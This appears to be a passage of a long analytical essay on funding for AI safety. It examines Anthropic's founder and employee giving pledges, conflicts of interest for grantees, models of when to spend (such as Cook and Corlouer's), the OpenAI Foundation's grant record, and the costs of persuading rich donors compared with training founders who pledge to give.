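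The founders' stated reasons for giving suggest recipients other than AI safety nonprofits. Amodei set out the 80% pledge in a January essay and connected it to the danger of extreme wealth concentration (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Money given for that reason could go to poor households or displaced workers. The US Treasury Secretary has said that at least one founder also plans to donate to Trump Accounts, a government-backed savings programme for American children.

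Anthropic's plans for its own fund suggest the same. The company says it does its AI safety research in-house and that the fund is for other kinds of work, with the labour market as its main example. The fund could therefore spend all $70 billion without paying for any outside AI safety research.

This leaves the staff as the most likely source. They know the subject, and many joined because they worried about it. But someone who spends all week on AI safety may feel that her job already covers that cause and give to something else. Animal welfare is popular among employees, and Shorb expects animal advocacy to receive "quite a bit" of new support.

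Other funders' records give some idea of how much might go to AI safety. The table applies the shares of their giving that went to AI safety to the employees' pledges and the match, worth about $66 billion at the listing price, and assumes donors spend the money evenly over ten years.

| If the AI safety share matches | Share | Total | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Pledge's recommended grants | about 1% | $0.7B | $0.07B |
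| Coefficient's giving in an outside count for 2017 to 2024 | 12% | $8B | $0.8B |
| Coefficient's own highest figure for 2025 | 35% | $23B | $2.3B |

The highest figure in the table would more than double the $1.85 billion that funders expect to give in 2026, while the lowest would hardly be noticeable. The lowest seems too pessimistic, because Anthropic's employees probably care more about AI risk than the average Founders Pledge member does. The highest may be too optimistic, because Coefficient has staff looking for AI grants full time, while an engineer choosing charities in her spare time may settle for ones she already knows.

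These donors' gifts should be safer for charities to accept than Sam Bankman-Fried's were. Jeff Kaufman pointed out to Transformer that Anthropic sells a real product, so charities shouldn't have to return gifts of honestly earned shares even if the AI boom ends badly. The shares could still lose most of their value before anyone donates them.

### Can AI shareholders fund their critics?

If a campaign persuaded governments to pause the development of the most powerful AI systems and Anthropic's shares fell by 10%, the four pools would together lose about $25 billion at the listing price. A donor who supported the campaign would have helped reduce her own fortune and the money her colleagues plan to give to charity by far more than the field's yearly budget.

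She could hesitate without being greedy. She could sincerely believe that a pause would be a mistake, partly because she has spent five years among people who think so. One commenter on the EA Forum predicted that donors from the AI industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Transformer says it is reasonable to suspect that little of the money will reach groups such as PauseAI, Evitable or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which all take a much harder line on AI development than Anthropic.

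Karnofsky has argued for work that helps companies reduce risks without slowing down. Critics call this motivated reasoning. He may still be right that companies will adopt cheap safety measures sooner than expensive ones, and funding the cheap ones could do a lot of good. But when many of the largest donors have the same reason to prefer one strategy, other strategies can run short of money even if every donor is sincere.

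The problem may not be universal. Tallinn invested in Anthropic, yet the evaluators he funds recommended grants to MIRI in 2025, and he could have overruled them. He is an unusual investor, though, because MIRI's co-founder convinced him about AI risk. Jacob Coxon, who warned when he left Anthropic that superintelligent AI could escape human control, has signed the 10% pledge. If he and others like him donate what they earned there, some of the company's wealth could go to its critics.

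The founders' giving also won't reduce their power over the company. Together they hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a special share, and a founder can keep a say in how those votes are cast after giving away 98% of the ordinary shares he held at the listing. A separate trust will be able to choose most of the board. A founder who gave away that much would have much less money at stake in a pause, but he would still be running a company that a pause would halt.

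Recipients may also change their behaviour. Wolfolds warns that nonprofits tend to reorient their programmes towards "where the money is". This matters most for groups that check AI companies' safety claims. In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic recommended independent reviews and required reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. But Karnofsky has noted that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the kinds of nonprofits that might do the reviews. A reviewer that owns no Anthropic shares could still depend on Anthropic's shareholders to pay its staff.

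A reviewer could avoid this by turning the money down. The Future of Life Institute already refuses donations from companies trying to build human-level AI, and a reviewer could extend that rule to gifts from those companies' employees. But refusing could mean giving up a lot of money, since those employees may soon be among the field's richest donors, and small groups often have nobody else to ask. Coefficient is the obvious alternative, although its main donors also invested in Anthropic.

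Donors can reduce the conflict by selling their shares before they choose any grants. If an employee's charitable account holds a broad stock fund instead, the amount she can give no longer depends on how well Anthropic does. But she can't sell most of her stock until the lock-up ends, and colleagues who expect the price to keep rising may not want to sell. Even after selling, she still has a salary from Anthropic, friends at the company and probably more shares. Similarly, Moskovitz and Tuna no longer profit personally from their stake, but the nonprofit that holds it still has more to give away if Anthropic does well.

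Another option is to let independent grantmakers decide where the money goes. If 200 employees pay into one fund, a grantee needn't worry about offending any one of them, but the grantmakers would still know where next year's money was coming from. Disclosure helps outsiders judge for themselves, and Transformer's article on the subject shows how tangled these relationships already are. The article disclosed gifts to its publisher from both Longview and Kaufman, on top of its funding from Coefficient.

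The most practical answer is probably to divide the work by who can do it credibly. Groups that review Anthropic should refuse money from its staff, or at least cap it at a small share of their budgets, while research groups that don't judge the company can accept more. Donors without AI shares, such as someone who made a fortune in property, would then do the most good by funding the reviewers and campaigners. This gives advisers another reason to court donors with older fortunes, who can pay for work that Anthropic's employees can't easily support.

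### Did the money come from making the danger worse?

Anthropic has said that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and it is one of the companies building the most powerful systems. The listing raised $81.3 billion for the company, about 44 times what funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026. On this view, effective altruists helped create a company that speeds up the danger, and its staff now want credit for donating part of the profits to reduce it.

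Anthropic's defenders can answer that others would have built the technology anyway, since OpenAI, where Amodei had been a researcher, would have carried on without him. This argument was fairly good in 2021 but has weakened as Anthropic has grown. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, roughly 12 times that of a year earlier, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026). A rival growing that fast gives every other lab a reason to hurry. Tallinn, who profited from Anthropic's success, names it among the competitors that made it impossible for DeepMind to stop and work on safety.

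A better defence is that Anthropic behaves differently from the company that would otherwise have taken its place. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to meet safety goals. Amodei also called for a limit on how quickly new frontier models are released. The company has reportedly committed to waiting 14 days before using newly trained models to help build their successors, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days.

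Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% that day. Investors may have been rewarding caution, but the shares were also joining major stock indices, and there were rumours of strong November sales. The episode suggests that a short delay needn't cost charities any money, but it doesn't show what Anthropic would do if a rival were about to overtake it, or if safety required a delay of two years.

The gifts can't settle whether Anthropic reduces the risk from AI overall, because nobody knows how much the gifts will lower it or how much, if at all, the company's part in the race has raised it. Suppose the donations reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9%. If Anthropic had earlier raised it from 9% to 10% by speeding up the race, the donations would only cancel that increase. If the race would have been just as fast without Anthropic, the whole percentage point would be a net reduction.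 AI researchers disagree about which case is closer to the truth, and the size of the pledges isn't evidence for either.

Much of this is irrelevant to a charity deciding whether to accept a donation today, because Anthropic already exists and refusing an employee's money wouldn't slow it down. The charity has to ask whether the gift would weaken its independence, or make Anthropic look safer than it is and so help the company attract staff and customers.

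A careers adviser, by contrast, can still influence who goes to work at Anthropic. If a student takes a job that an equally good engineer would otherwise have filled, the company moves no faster and charities may gain a donor. But AI companies compete fiercely for talent, and an exceptional hire would speed up the work. The financial case is also much weaker than it was for the first employees. Someone who joins now gets the lower match, and even a tenfold rise from the listing price would require Anthropic to be worth $15 trillion.

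## What a later dollar is worth: timing, AI forecasts and the coming wave of money

Most of Anthropic's promised shares can't reach a charity before spring 2027, and someone who starts a company today may have nothing to donate until 2033. That wait is tolerable for many causes, since a mosquito net bought in 2033 will protect a child about as well as one bought now. But research on controlling advanced AI is worth far less if it comes after the systems it was supposed to control.

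### The price of seven years

The 10% discount rate in earlier examples reduces a dollar's value by about 9% each year, so a dollar arriving in seven years is worth 51 cents. If the value falls by 20% a year instead, that dollar is worth about 21 cents, and at 30% a year it is worth about 8 cents.

One way to choose a discount rate is to estimate the chance that the money will come too late. Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance that AI advances so far that ordinary safety work no longer matters, because people have either solved the problem or lost control. A dollar that takes seven years to arrive then has a 21% chance of being in time, and one that takes three years has a 51% chance. So a 20% annual discount suits someone who thinks there is about an even chance of AI reaching that point within three years.

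Some donors do think on that timescale. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* discusses how much to give before the end of 2029 and mentions people who expect "the singularity", a runaway acceleration of AI progress, that year. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, suggested a longer timescale in July 2026, telling Asterisk that if the heads of the AI companies are right, the world may be 10 or 20 years from life after artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly anything a person can.

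| Even odds that the deadline passes within | Yearly loss | Value of a dollar in 3 years | Value of a dollar in 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | about 30% | 34 cents | 8 cents |
| 3 years | about 20% | 51 cents | 21 cents |
| 10 years | about 7% | 81 cents | 62 cents |
| 20 years | about 3% | 90 cents | 78 cents |

Neither date comes from a careful forecast, and the real chance will vary from year to year. But a dollar that arrives in seven years is worth nearly four times as much on the slowest view as on the fast one, so two people who agree about everything else could disagree about whether to train founders.

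### A model of when to spend

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, tried to calculate the best spending schedule. They imagined a single funder who controls all the money meant for AI safety. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. If $M$ is the money, $r$ its growth rate, and $x_R$ and $x_I$ the spending on research and influence, then

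$$\frac{dM}{dt} = rM - x_R - x_I$$

Spending builds up a stock of research and a stock of influence, with steeply diminishing returns. Cook guessed that doubling a year's research spending would produce only 1.23 times as much new research, and that doubling spending on influence would produce 1.15 times as much. Research also loses about 3% of its value a year, and influence loses half its value in under three years, for example because new AI companies appear.

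The two stocks combine into one measure of preparedness, $S$. If AGI arrives in a given year, the chance that it goes well is

$$Q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-l(S-S_0)}}$$

This is an S-shaped curve. $S_0$ is the preparedness needed for even odds of success, and $l$ sets how steep the curve is around that point. Extra preparedness hardly helps at the bottom of the curve, helps a lot in the middle and hardly helps again at the top. A computer then looks for the spending schedule with the highest score:

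$$U = \int_0^\infty Q(t)\,p(t)\,e^{-\delta t}\,dt$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance that AGI arrives at time $t$, and δ is a discount of 2% a year for other catastrophes that would make the work pointless. The score is roughly the overall chance of success, with later successes counting for slightly less. The funder starts with $4 billion, which grows by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5%.

The table shows the share of its money the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030, with a range where Cook and Corlouer give more than one figure.

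| Median date for AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 6–8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–9% |

They estimated actual spending at no more than 3% a year, so every cell implied that donors should spend faster. The best schedule did 1.6% to 39% better than spending a steady 4% a year, with the largest gains when AGI was close.

The "hard" column has the widest spread because of the S-shaped curve. When safety is hard, the funder has to spend fast to reach the steep part of the curve at all if AGI is near, but can save until it has enough to make a difference if AGI is decades away.

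A higher discount rate, a larger starting fortune or less sharply diminishing returns all favour spending faster. Slower growth in the movement's wealth favours spending more slowly, though still above 3%. A "fire alarm", meaning a year's warning that AGI is about to arrive, raises the score by 56% if the funder can spend a fifth of its money in that year. It also makes faster spending beforehand slightly better, even though one might expect a funder to save for the emergency.

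The model's figure for starting money soon went out of date. Cook and Corlouer published in October 2022, and more than half of the wealth they counted across the movement belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange collapsed the next month. Halving the starting money in the model cuts the score from 0.32 to 0.22.

The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook admits spending as little as five minutes on some of them. A commenter on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought the 2% figure for catastrophes other than AI was much too high. The commenter was also puzzled that the heaviest spending came after the most likely date for AGI, and asked whether this was a reason to reject the model. The authors thought the model's biggest weakness was that it leaves out research funded by other people. It also assumes that spending can't delay AGI, so it can't account for a successful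 campaign for a pause.

The assumption that the funder's money grows in proportion to what it already has looks at least as doubtful in 2026, because people in AI safety expect several enormous new donors in quick succession. Cook and Corlouer ran preliminary tests in which new funders arrived and doubted that this would change their advice much, but they weren't imagining hundreds of billions of dollars.

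In a follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) estimated what a funder gains by changing its mind about when AGI will come. Switching from near-certainty in medium timelines to near-certainty in short ones, and spending accordingly, raised the score by 40%, while the opposite switch raised it by 20%. If those figures are right, spending too slowly when AGI comes early is worse than spending too fast when it comes later.

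Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna are now much closer to the model's advice than the movement was in 2022. Coefficient Giving's $2 billion budget for 2026 is nearly 10% of the roughly $21 billion they had in late 2025, or about 8% if other donors supply a fifth of the budget. These sums cover all their causes, while the model covers only AI safety.

### The case for waiting

Economists had an older argument for giving later. Philip Trammell modelled a philanthropist who earns steady interest and cares nearly as much about future people as about people alive now, and concluded that such a donor should often invest the money first. For example, a dollar that grows by 5% a year becomes about $11.50 after 50 years. With a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe that makes the money useless, its expected value is still about $7.

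That argument holds only if investments grow fast enough to offset the fall in a donation's value. If a donated dollar loses 20% of its value a year, investments have to grow by 25% a year to break even, and at a 30% loss by 43%, rates that ordinary shares don't sustain for long.

Will MacAskill thinks AI shares might grow fast enough to make waiting to donate worthwhile. If they grew tenfold in three years, a dollar invested today would be worth $5.10 to a donor, even if the good each dollar could do fell by 20% a year. He also rejects the idea of a hard deadline for giving. He argues on the Forethought podcast that donors should spend most of their money during the "intelligence explosion", the period when AI systems rapidly improve AI, rather than before it. A charity today may need a year to find ten good researchers. Once AI systems can fully replace human researchers, the charity could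 immediately put thousands of these systems to work on pandemic defences, computer security or understanding how AI models work. Large institutions would be slow to adapt, so a donor who moved quickly might achieve far more per dollar than usual.

MacAskill himself raises several problems with waiting. New money could crowd out the donor's own, and a richer world might offer worse opportunities. A donor's values could also change while the money grows, although she could guard against this by irrevocably handing the money to an independent foundation. His deepest worry is that giving well may depend on trying things in the real world and learning from the results, which more AI labour cannot speed up. He also thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

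According to Manifund, a draft of his argument suggested that a large donor give about 5% of her budget before the end of 2029. Manifund's reply recommends 30% to 50%, mainly because the other future donors already own AI shares, so their money would grow along with hers. A gift of $1 billion now might supply half of a year's funding. If she waits for that money to grow tenfold, the $100 billion a year that Manifund expects from new donors will also have grown tenfold, and her $10 billion will be 1% of the total. If new donors were expected to give $40 billion a year instead, her share would still be only about 2.4%.

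This comparison assumes that a donor's impact depends on her share of total funding. If AI labour creates a hundred times as many good projects, a 1% share then could do more good than a 50% share does today. Another answer in the reply is that someone who waits until AI can run her foundation, and then gives that AI hundreds of billions of dollars to make AI safe, has already handed over a lot of control.

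Manifund's role depends on moving donations now, and one of its suggestions was to give $100 million to its own regranting programme. Still, the two sides are closer than 5% and 50% suggest. MacAskill would also fund today's best opportunities, perhaps with hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and he especially likes spending that prepares for larger gifts later. Manifund replies that most ordinary grants do this, because they start organisations and funders learn from them what works.

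A critic quoted in the comments on *Contra MacAskill* argued more bluntly that by the time the investments pay off, everyone will be dead, the battle will be lost, or humanity will be winning and money will be plentiful. A commenter named Carol N replied that MacAskill cares about more than survival. He thinks some futures in which humanity survives are far better than others, so money could still matter a great deal after the immediate danger has passed.

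Models differ on whether money left over when AGI arrives has any value. In Cook and Corlouer's model, it is worthless. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes another model, in which donors still benefit from it. The second assumption is reasonable for a donor with many goals. For AI safety funding, the first is closer to the truth, which favors giving early.

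### When everyone else's money arrives

Jeff Kaufman reached a similar conclusion in December 2025 without relying on any forecast of AI. He normally donates half his income and was considering whether to donate some of his savings too. Many Anthropic employees had views like his, and if the company listed its shares, they might soon give billions to the causes he cared about.

He imagined that other people would give his favourite charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and that he had $200,000 to add.

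| | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| He gives it all now | $1.2M | $10.0M |
| He splits it evenly | $1.1M | $10.1M |

The two rows differ by $100,000. That sum raises the charity's budget by 9% this year but by only 1% next year. The charity can probably do more with the money this year, especially if it uses it to prepare for the larger budget. Kaufman regretted not having given more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began to fund it, and he didn't want to repeat the mistake.

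A simple version of this idea is that the value of the next dollar is proportional to $1/F$, where $F$ is the field's total funding that year. If AI safety funding rises from $566 million in 2025 to the forecast $1.85 billion in 2026, a dollar in 2026 does 31% as much good as one in 2025. This loss is in addition to any loss from AI arriving too soon. If a dollar seven years from now is worth 21 cents because of the delay alone, it would be worth about 4 cents if the field also had five times as much money by then.

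Cook and Corlouer's model gives some support for the general pattern that extra money adds less as the total grows. Raising the starting fortune from $400 million to $4 billion adds about 6 percentage points to the score for every extra billion, while going from $4 billion to $40 billion adds about 1 point per billion.

Large funders can reduce this difference but not eliminate it, since nobody knows how much money is coming or when. If Coefficient Giving expects a lot of new money, it can spend more now and less later. If it could do this perfectly, a dollar would do equal good in both years, and a small donor would have no reason to rush. To some extent it has shifted its spending this way. Alexander Berger told Asterisk that donors with cash should probably spend faster, partly because there may be fewer urgent gaps to fill once the new money arrives.

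Kaufman's example shows how hard it is to predict when new money will arrive. When he wrote, a prediction market put the median date for Anthropic's listing at June 2027, and people were discussing a valuation of $300 billion. Anthropic listed seven months earlier, at five times that valuation. Yet a year after he wrote, most of its staff still couldn't donate their shares, so small gifts could make a large difference for longer than his example assumed.

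The value of a later dollar also depends on which group receives it. New donors from AI companies will probably fund research into the inner workings of AI models, so money for that could soon be plentiful. PauseAI US won't have many other donors in 2030, so a dollar would add more there, though it may still arrive too late.

### Forty billion dollars a year, or four

Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, made the most widely quoted estimate of the coming money in *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026). She valued the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $220 billion and added what Anthropic's founders and employees had promised, for a total of roughly $370 billion. The Next Web reports that giving away 10% of that each year would provide charities with close to $40 billion annually. An essay responding to hers, *philanthropy needs ambitious projects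 immediately*, used a figure of $50 billion and warned that nobody was ready to spend it.

The founders' pledge, the employees' pledges and the company match are worth about $178 billion at Anthropic's listing price. Adding $220 billion for the OpenAI Foundation brings the total to almost $400 billion, the figure Berger used in July. People therefore disagree less about the size of the fortune than about how quickly its owners will give it away.

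Reich pointed out that in earlier waves of new wealth, the rich donated about 1% to 1.5% of their wealth a year, even after famous campaigns to encourage giving. The table applies several giving rates to Ransohoff's $370 billion. The last column assumes that 12% of donations go to AI safety, the share that an outside count found in Coefficient's giving from 2017 to 2024.

| Yearly payout | Where the rate comes from | All causes | AI safety at 12% |
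|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 1.5% | Reich's figure for past giving | $4B to $6B | $0.4B to $0.7B |
| 5% | Legal minimum for private foundations | $19B | $2.2B |
| 10% | Ransohoff's assumption | $37B | $4.4B |
| 20% | Berger's impression of donor-advised funds | $74B | $8.9B |

Berger thought 10% was "not a crazy assumption" but stressed that everything depends on the value of two volatile companies. He also thought Ransohoff was too quick to treat the money as a break with the past. Forty billion dollars is less than a tenth of what Americans already give each year, and about the size of the cuts to US foreign aid in 2025. He does, however, expect historically large increases for AI safety.

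Donor-advised funds could delay much of the coming money. Allardice and Goldberg (2026) write in *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists* that these accounts hold over $300 billion and pay out around a quarter of it a year, but that a substantial part of the payout goes to other donor-advised funds. The companies that run the accounts usually charge fees on the money they hold, so they have no financial reason to speed up payouts. Allardice runs GiveDirectly and Goldberg founded Founders Pledge, and both would benefit if donors gave sooner. Berger is less worried about the accounts, but Reich replied that a healthy average payout rate can hide many donors who leave their money untouched for life.

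Reich also thought the estimate could be too low, because people who believe AI will bring abundance within 10 or 20 years should expect charity to be less necessary afterwards and should give most of their money before then. He said that if Anthropic's newly rich have "the courage of their convictions", they will spend their money quickly.

### What the OpenAI Foundation has paid

The OpenAI Foundation is the largest pool in the estimate, and its record so far is closer to Reich's low rate than to Ransohoff's 10%.

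| When | Purpose | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | All grants | $7.6M | Paid |
| 2025 | 208 community nonprofits | $40.5M | Granted |
| October 2025 | Health and "AI resilience" | $25B | Promised, with no time frame |
| March 2026 | All programmes | at least $1B in a year | Promised |
| June 2026 | AI resilience | over $130M | Grants in preparation; no list of recipients by 1 November |
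| October 2026 | 163 community nonprofits | $50M | Recipients announced |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). About $2 million of the 2024 money was for AI safety, split between a fund at the Meridian Institute, which has since closed, and a research grant to the University of California, Berkeley. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) notes that the $25 billion promise had no schedule. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes the latest community grants, which help nonprofits such as arts groups and local newsrooms explore AI.

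By late September 2026 the foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements for all causes and paid out nearly $200 million, according to a report that Manifund cites. Its $1 billion goal counts agreements, so it could meet the goal before paying out most of the money. Even if it paid the full billion within a year, that would be less than 0.5% of a $220 billion stake.

AI safety will get only part of this. The resilience programme covers dangerous AI models but also pandemics, cyberattacks and AI's effects on young people. The foundation has separately promised $250 million to help workers and economies adapt to AI, as The Insider's *Фонд OpenAI выделит $250 млн на исследования об адаптации работников* reports. It has also joined the Rockefeller Foundation in a $50 million project on city services. It has publicly named only three people on the resilience team, and safety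 groups have no way to apply for a grant. Manifund's estimate of $250 million for AI safety in 2026 therefore rests mostly on grants that outsiders can't yet check.

### How fast can AI safety groups grow?

Organisations can grow quickly when they have money. BlueDot Impact went from 6 staff to 20 in six months and plans to reach about 50 within another year. But hiring is easier to measure than good work, and BlueDot's grants are small, averaging about $7,200 across the 1,276 it had made by November 2026. At that size, it would take roughly 139,000 grants to give away $1 billion.

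Coefficient has responded by looking for bigger projects. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, which invites founders to start new AI safety organisations with as little as $200,000. They can later receive $200 million or more. Coefficient has staff to choose such grants, but not many. Manifund counts 43 grantmakers on Coefficient's AI teams, or one for about every $23 million of the $1 billion planned for 2026.

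Other grantmakers have struggled to distribute much smaller sums. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million. Ethan Ashkie, who runs the organisation behind the fund, admitted that the process "created confusion and uncertainty", upset some evaluators and delayed decisions. Some applications that evaluators had recommended never went forward. Lightcone Commons planned a first round of $15 million to $25 million, which grew to about $45 million. It had published no results a week after its target date.

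There is plenty of demand for smaller sums. In 2026 a new programme, grantmaking.ai, received 581 applications for $1 million in grants. Its reviewers endorsed 91 projects, and it funded 33. It could probably have put an extra $2 million to good use, but we can infer little from this about where an extra $2 billion would go.

If the field could double its useful spending every year, it would take about 15 months to get from $1.85 billion to the $4.4 billion in Ransohoff's scenario. If spending grew 50% a year, it would take a little over two years. Coefficient's own AI commitments have more than doubled each year since 2024, but the recipients still have to hire people to put that money to use.

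Delaying a grant also limits how much money a group can use later. Suppose a research group has ten people and can double in size each year without its work getting worse. If it gets a grant now, it will have 80 people in three years, but if the grant comes a year later, it will have only 40 by then and be able to use half as much of the new money.

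## Comparing the cases: speed, cost, reach and reliability

If a year's delay can halve how much money a research group can use later, an approach that pays out quickly has an advantage regardless of the amount it raises. The table compares the seven cases. Sums are for AI safety unless marked "all causes".

| Case | First step | First AI safety money | Paid | Pledged | Known cost | Main failure |
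|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell with Moskovitz and Tuna | 2011 | 2015 | Unknown; $351M committed in 2025 | Over $1B in 2026 | Unknown | The field depends on one couple |
| Tallinn, Musk and Buterin | 2009 (Tallinn meets Yudkowsky) | About 2012 | Tallinn: $51M in 2024, all causes; Musk: at least $5.8M; Buterin: unknown | Tallinn: at least $42M for 2024, all causes | One afternoon; the rest unknown | May have helped start AI companies |
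| Founders Pledge and Longview | 2015 and 2018 | Unknown | Founders Pledge: $1.9B, all causes; Longview: $266M directed to AI by June 2026 | Founders Pledge: $13.6B, all causes | Founders Pledge: $11.6M in 2025; Longview: unknown | Few Founders Pledge gifts go to AI safety |
| 80,000 Hours and earning to give | 2011 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Most donors give little |
| FTX | 2012 | 2022 | Unknown; about $32M awarded | $100M to $1B planned for the first year, all causes | One lunch; the rest unknown | Fraud |
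| Founding to Give | 2024 | None yet | None known | About half of founders' proceeds, all causes | £520,000 | No known sales before the programme closed |
| Anthropic | 2010 (Amodei's pledge) | Unknown | $40M from the company, for advocacy | About $248B, all causes | Unknown | Founders can withdraw their pledges |

Donors who were already rich gave sooner. Tallinn and Tuna each made AI safety grants three or four years after a first meeting, while Bankman-Fried took ten. Amodei made his pledge 16 years ago, and Anthropic's staff still can't give away most of their shares. The comparison is a little unfair to the earners, because it counts the years they spent getting rich. An Anthropic engineer who has already chosen a charity could give within days of getting access to her shares.

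The cost column has the most gaps. Only Founding to Give has a nearly complete figure, and it hasn't raised anything yet. Founders Pledge's *Our Impact Model* gives the organization's unaudited operating expenses for 2025. Nobody seems to have recorded what GiveWell spent advising Moskovitz and Tuna, though that advice has probably produced more AI safety funding than the other six cases combined. Dividing money paid by money spent therefore can't give a reliable return for AI safety in any of the seven cases.

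Persuading existing funders has raised more money so far, but wealth creation leads if pledges count. Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund supplied $444 million (78%) of the $566 million that Manifund listed for 2025, almost all of it from people who were rich before they funded AI safety. The largest known sum from wealth creation is FTX's $32 million in awards. However, Anthropic's pledges and fund are worth about 18 times the total pledged by Founders Pledge's members.

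Promises from people who are already rich aren't very reliable either. Of the American billionaires who signed the Giving Pledge in 2010, 32 are still billionaires, and their combined wealth has grown by 166% since then, after inflation, according to Fortune. Another 11 are no longer billionaires, mainly because their fortunes shrank rather than because they gave them away. Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders* roughly estimates that Musk, who signed in 2012, gives about $250 million a year through his foundation. That would be less than 0.1% of his wealth, and little of it goes to AI safety. Jed McCaleb, whose foundation's $20 million a year for AI safety seems never to have arrived, signed the pledge in 2025.

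Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe" (KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). He still expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones. A sceptic on the EA Forum has offered to bet at even odds that Amodei will have donated less than $1 billion by June 2027.

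Persuasion has also worked less well recently than its early successes suggest. Daily news coverage of AI should make an adviser's job easier, but an earlier edition of Manifund's bulletin found that it "hasn't yet translated into lots of AI safety dollars" from new converts. Much of the recent growth in funding came from Moskovitz and Tuna, who started funding the field 11 years ago.

### How effort is divided

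Far more paid staff work on persuading donors than on creating them. Founders Pledge has over 70 staff, Longview 37 and Astralis 12, and Coefficient's partnerships team had ten at the end of 2025, about 130 in total. If each employee at the other three groups costs $250,000 a year, the same guess as before, the four groups including Founders Pledge spend about $26 million a year.

They belong to a network of more than 70 organisations that raise or direct money for effective charities (Moore, 2026, *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*). Coefficient gives such groups about $7 million a year and often pays only part of their budgets. If it typically pays half, the groups it supports spend about $14 million. Some of that may already be counted in the $26 million, so a reasonable range for the whole network is $26 million to $40 million.

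Most of this effort has little to do with AI. Outside Coefficient and GiveWell, only about 20% of the money that the network moved in 2025 went to catastrophic risks of any kind, down from 30% the year before. Manifund estimates that about 18 of Longview's staff work on AI safety. Adding everyone at Astralis and some of Coefficient's team gives 30 to 40 people, but many of them mostly investigate grants rather than meet donors. The number who raise money for AI safety could be as low as 15.

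| Type of effort | People | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading donors, all causes | at least 130 | $26M to $40M |
| Persuading donors, AI safety only | 15 to 40 | $4M to $10M |
| Programmes for founders | unknown | $0.35M to $2M |
| Earning to give, all causes | 700 to 1,500 | outside the yardstick |

The low figure for founders is the cost of one Founding to Give cohort. The high figure adds the $1.5 million that Surplus raised, although Surplus doesn't ask founders to give, and about $150,000 for High Impact Professionals, which helps people in mid-career find better jobs or donate more. Its entrepreneurship track is a small part of its work. With the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff, it reports about 70 new giving pledges in 2025. On these ranges, persuasion receives between 13 and 110 times as much money as founder programmes. The gap will widen in 2027, when AIM's programme is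 gone.

People earning to give on a salary get little organised support. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem (MCF 2024 memo)* (2024) listed earning to give among the gaps that new projects could fill. Giving What We Can opened a club for such donors in December 2024 and closed it four months later, as it cut back on projects (Moore (2024), in *Earning to Give (EtG) Pledge Club*).

The number of people earning to give depends on the definition. About 15% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey called it their main strategy, up from 10% two years earlier. Applying 15% to the 2019 estimate of 4,700 to 10,000 active members gives 700 to 1,500 people. But in 2020, the last year the survey asked about donations, the median person in this group gave only $2,000, according to *Debate: Are enough EAs earning to give?*, an EA Forum thread. About 21% gave $20,000 or more. If that share still holds,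 between 150 and 310 people earning to give donate that much.

The yardstick leaves out earners' own working years. Counting them would reverse the comparison of effort, since perhaps 1,000 careers involve much more work than 130 advisers do.

Budgets leave out some of the effort, such as researchers meeting donors for coffee, rich friends persuading each other, and student groups talking members into or out of finance. 80,000 Hours doesn't publish how much of its advice concerns earning to give, and nobody knows how many committed people are building companies outside any programme. The roughly 2,650 Anthropic employees in the company's donation match may outnumber all the people who call themselves earners, but most of them probably took the job for other reasons.

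### Two ways to spend $1 million

Suppose two funders each spend $1 million on fundraising for AI safety, starting in December 2026. One hires advisers to work with people who are already rich, and the other trains founders who promise to give, on AIM's terms.

The first funder can pay for four years of an adviser's work at $250,000 a year. Advisers don't publish how many people they approach, how many agree or how rich those people are, so the first three factors of the yardstick have to be combined into a single number, the money directed per dollar spent. For Longview in 2025 it was about $12, based on its latest total of over $75 million and the same guess about staff costs.

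About half of Longview's money up to the end of 2025 went to AI. Giving What We Can's adjustments left a fifth of its recorded donations, and the example uses that as the counterfactual share. It also assumes that the money takes three years to arrive, as it did with Tallinn, and uses a discount rate of 10% a year:

$$\$12\text{M} \times 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.75 \approx \$0.90\text{M}$$

AIM spent about $29,000 per company, so the second funder can train the founders of 34 companies. The example again assumes that a tenth of them raise venture capital. In Shulman's data, the average venture-backed team made $9.2 million in 2006 dollars, or about $15 million today. Under the earlier formula for AIM's pledge, a founder who makes more than about $1.1 million gives an extra $0.4X - 0.45$ million, where $X$ is the amount she makes in millions. Applying this formula to each band of the start-up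 data, with two founders per company, gives an average of about $5.5 million in extra donations per venture-backed team.

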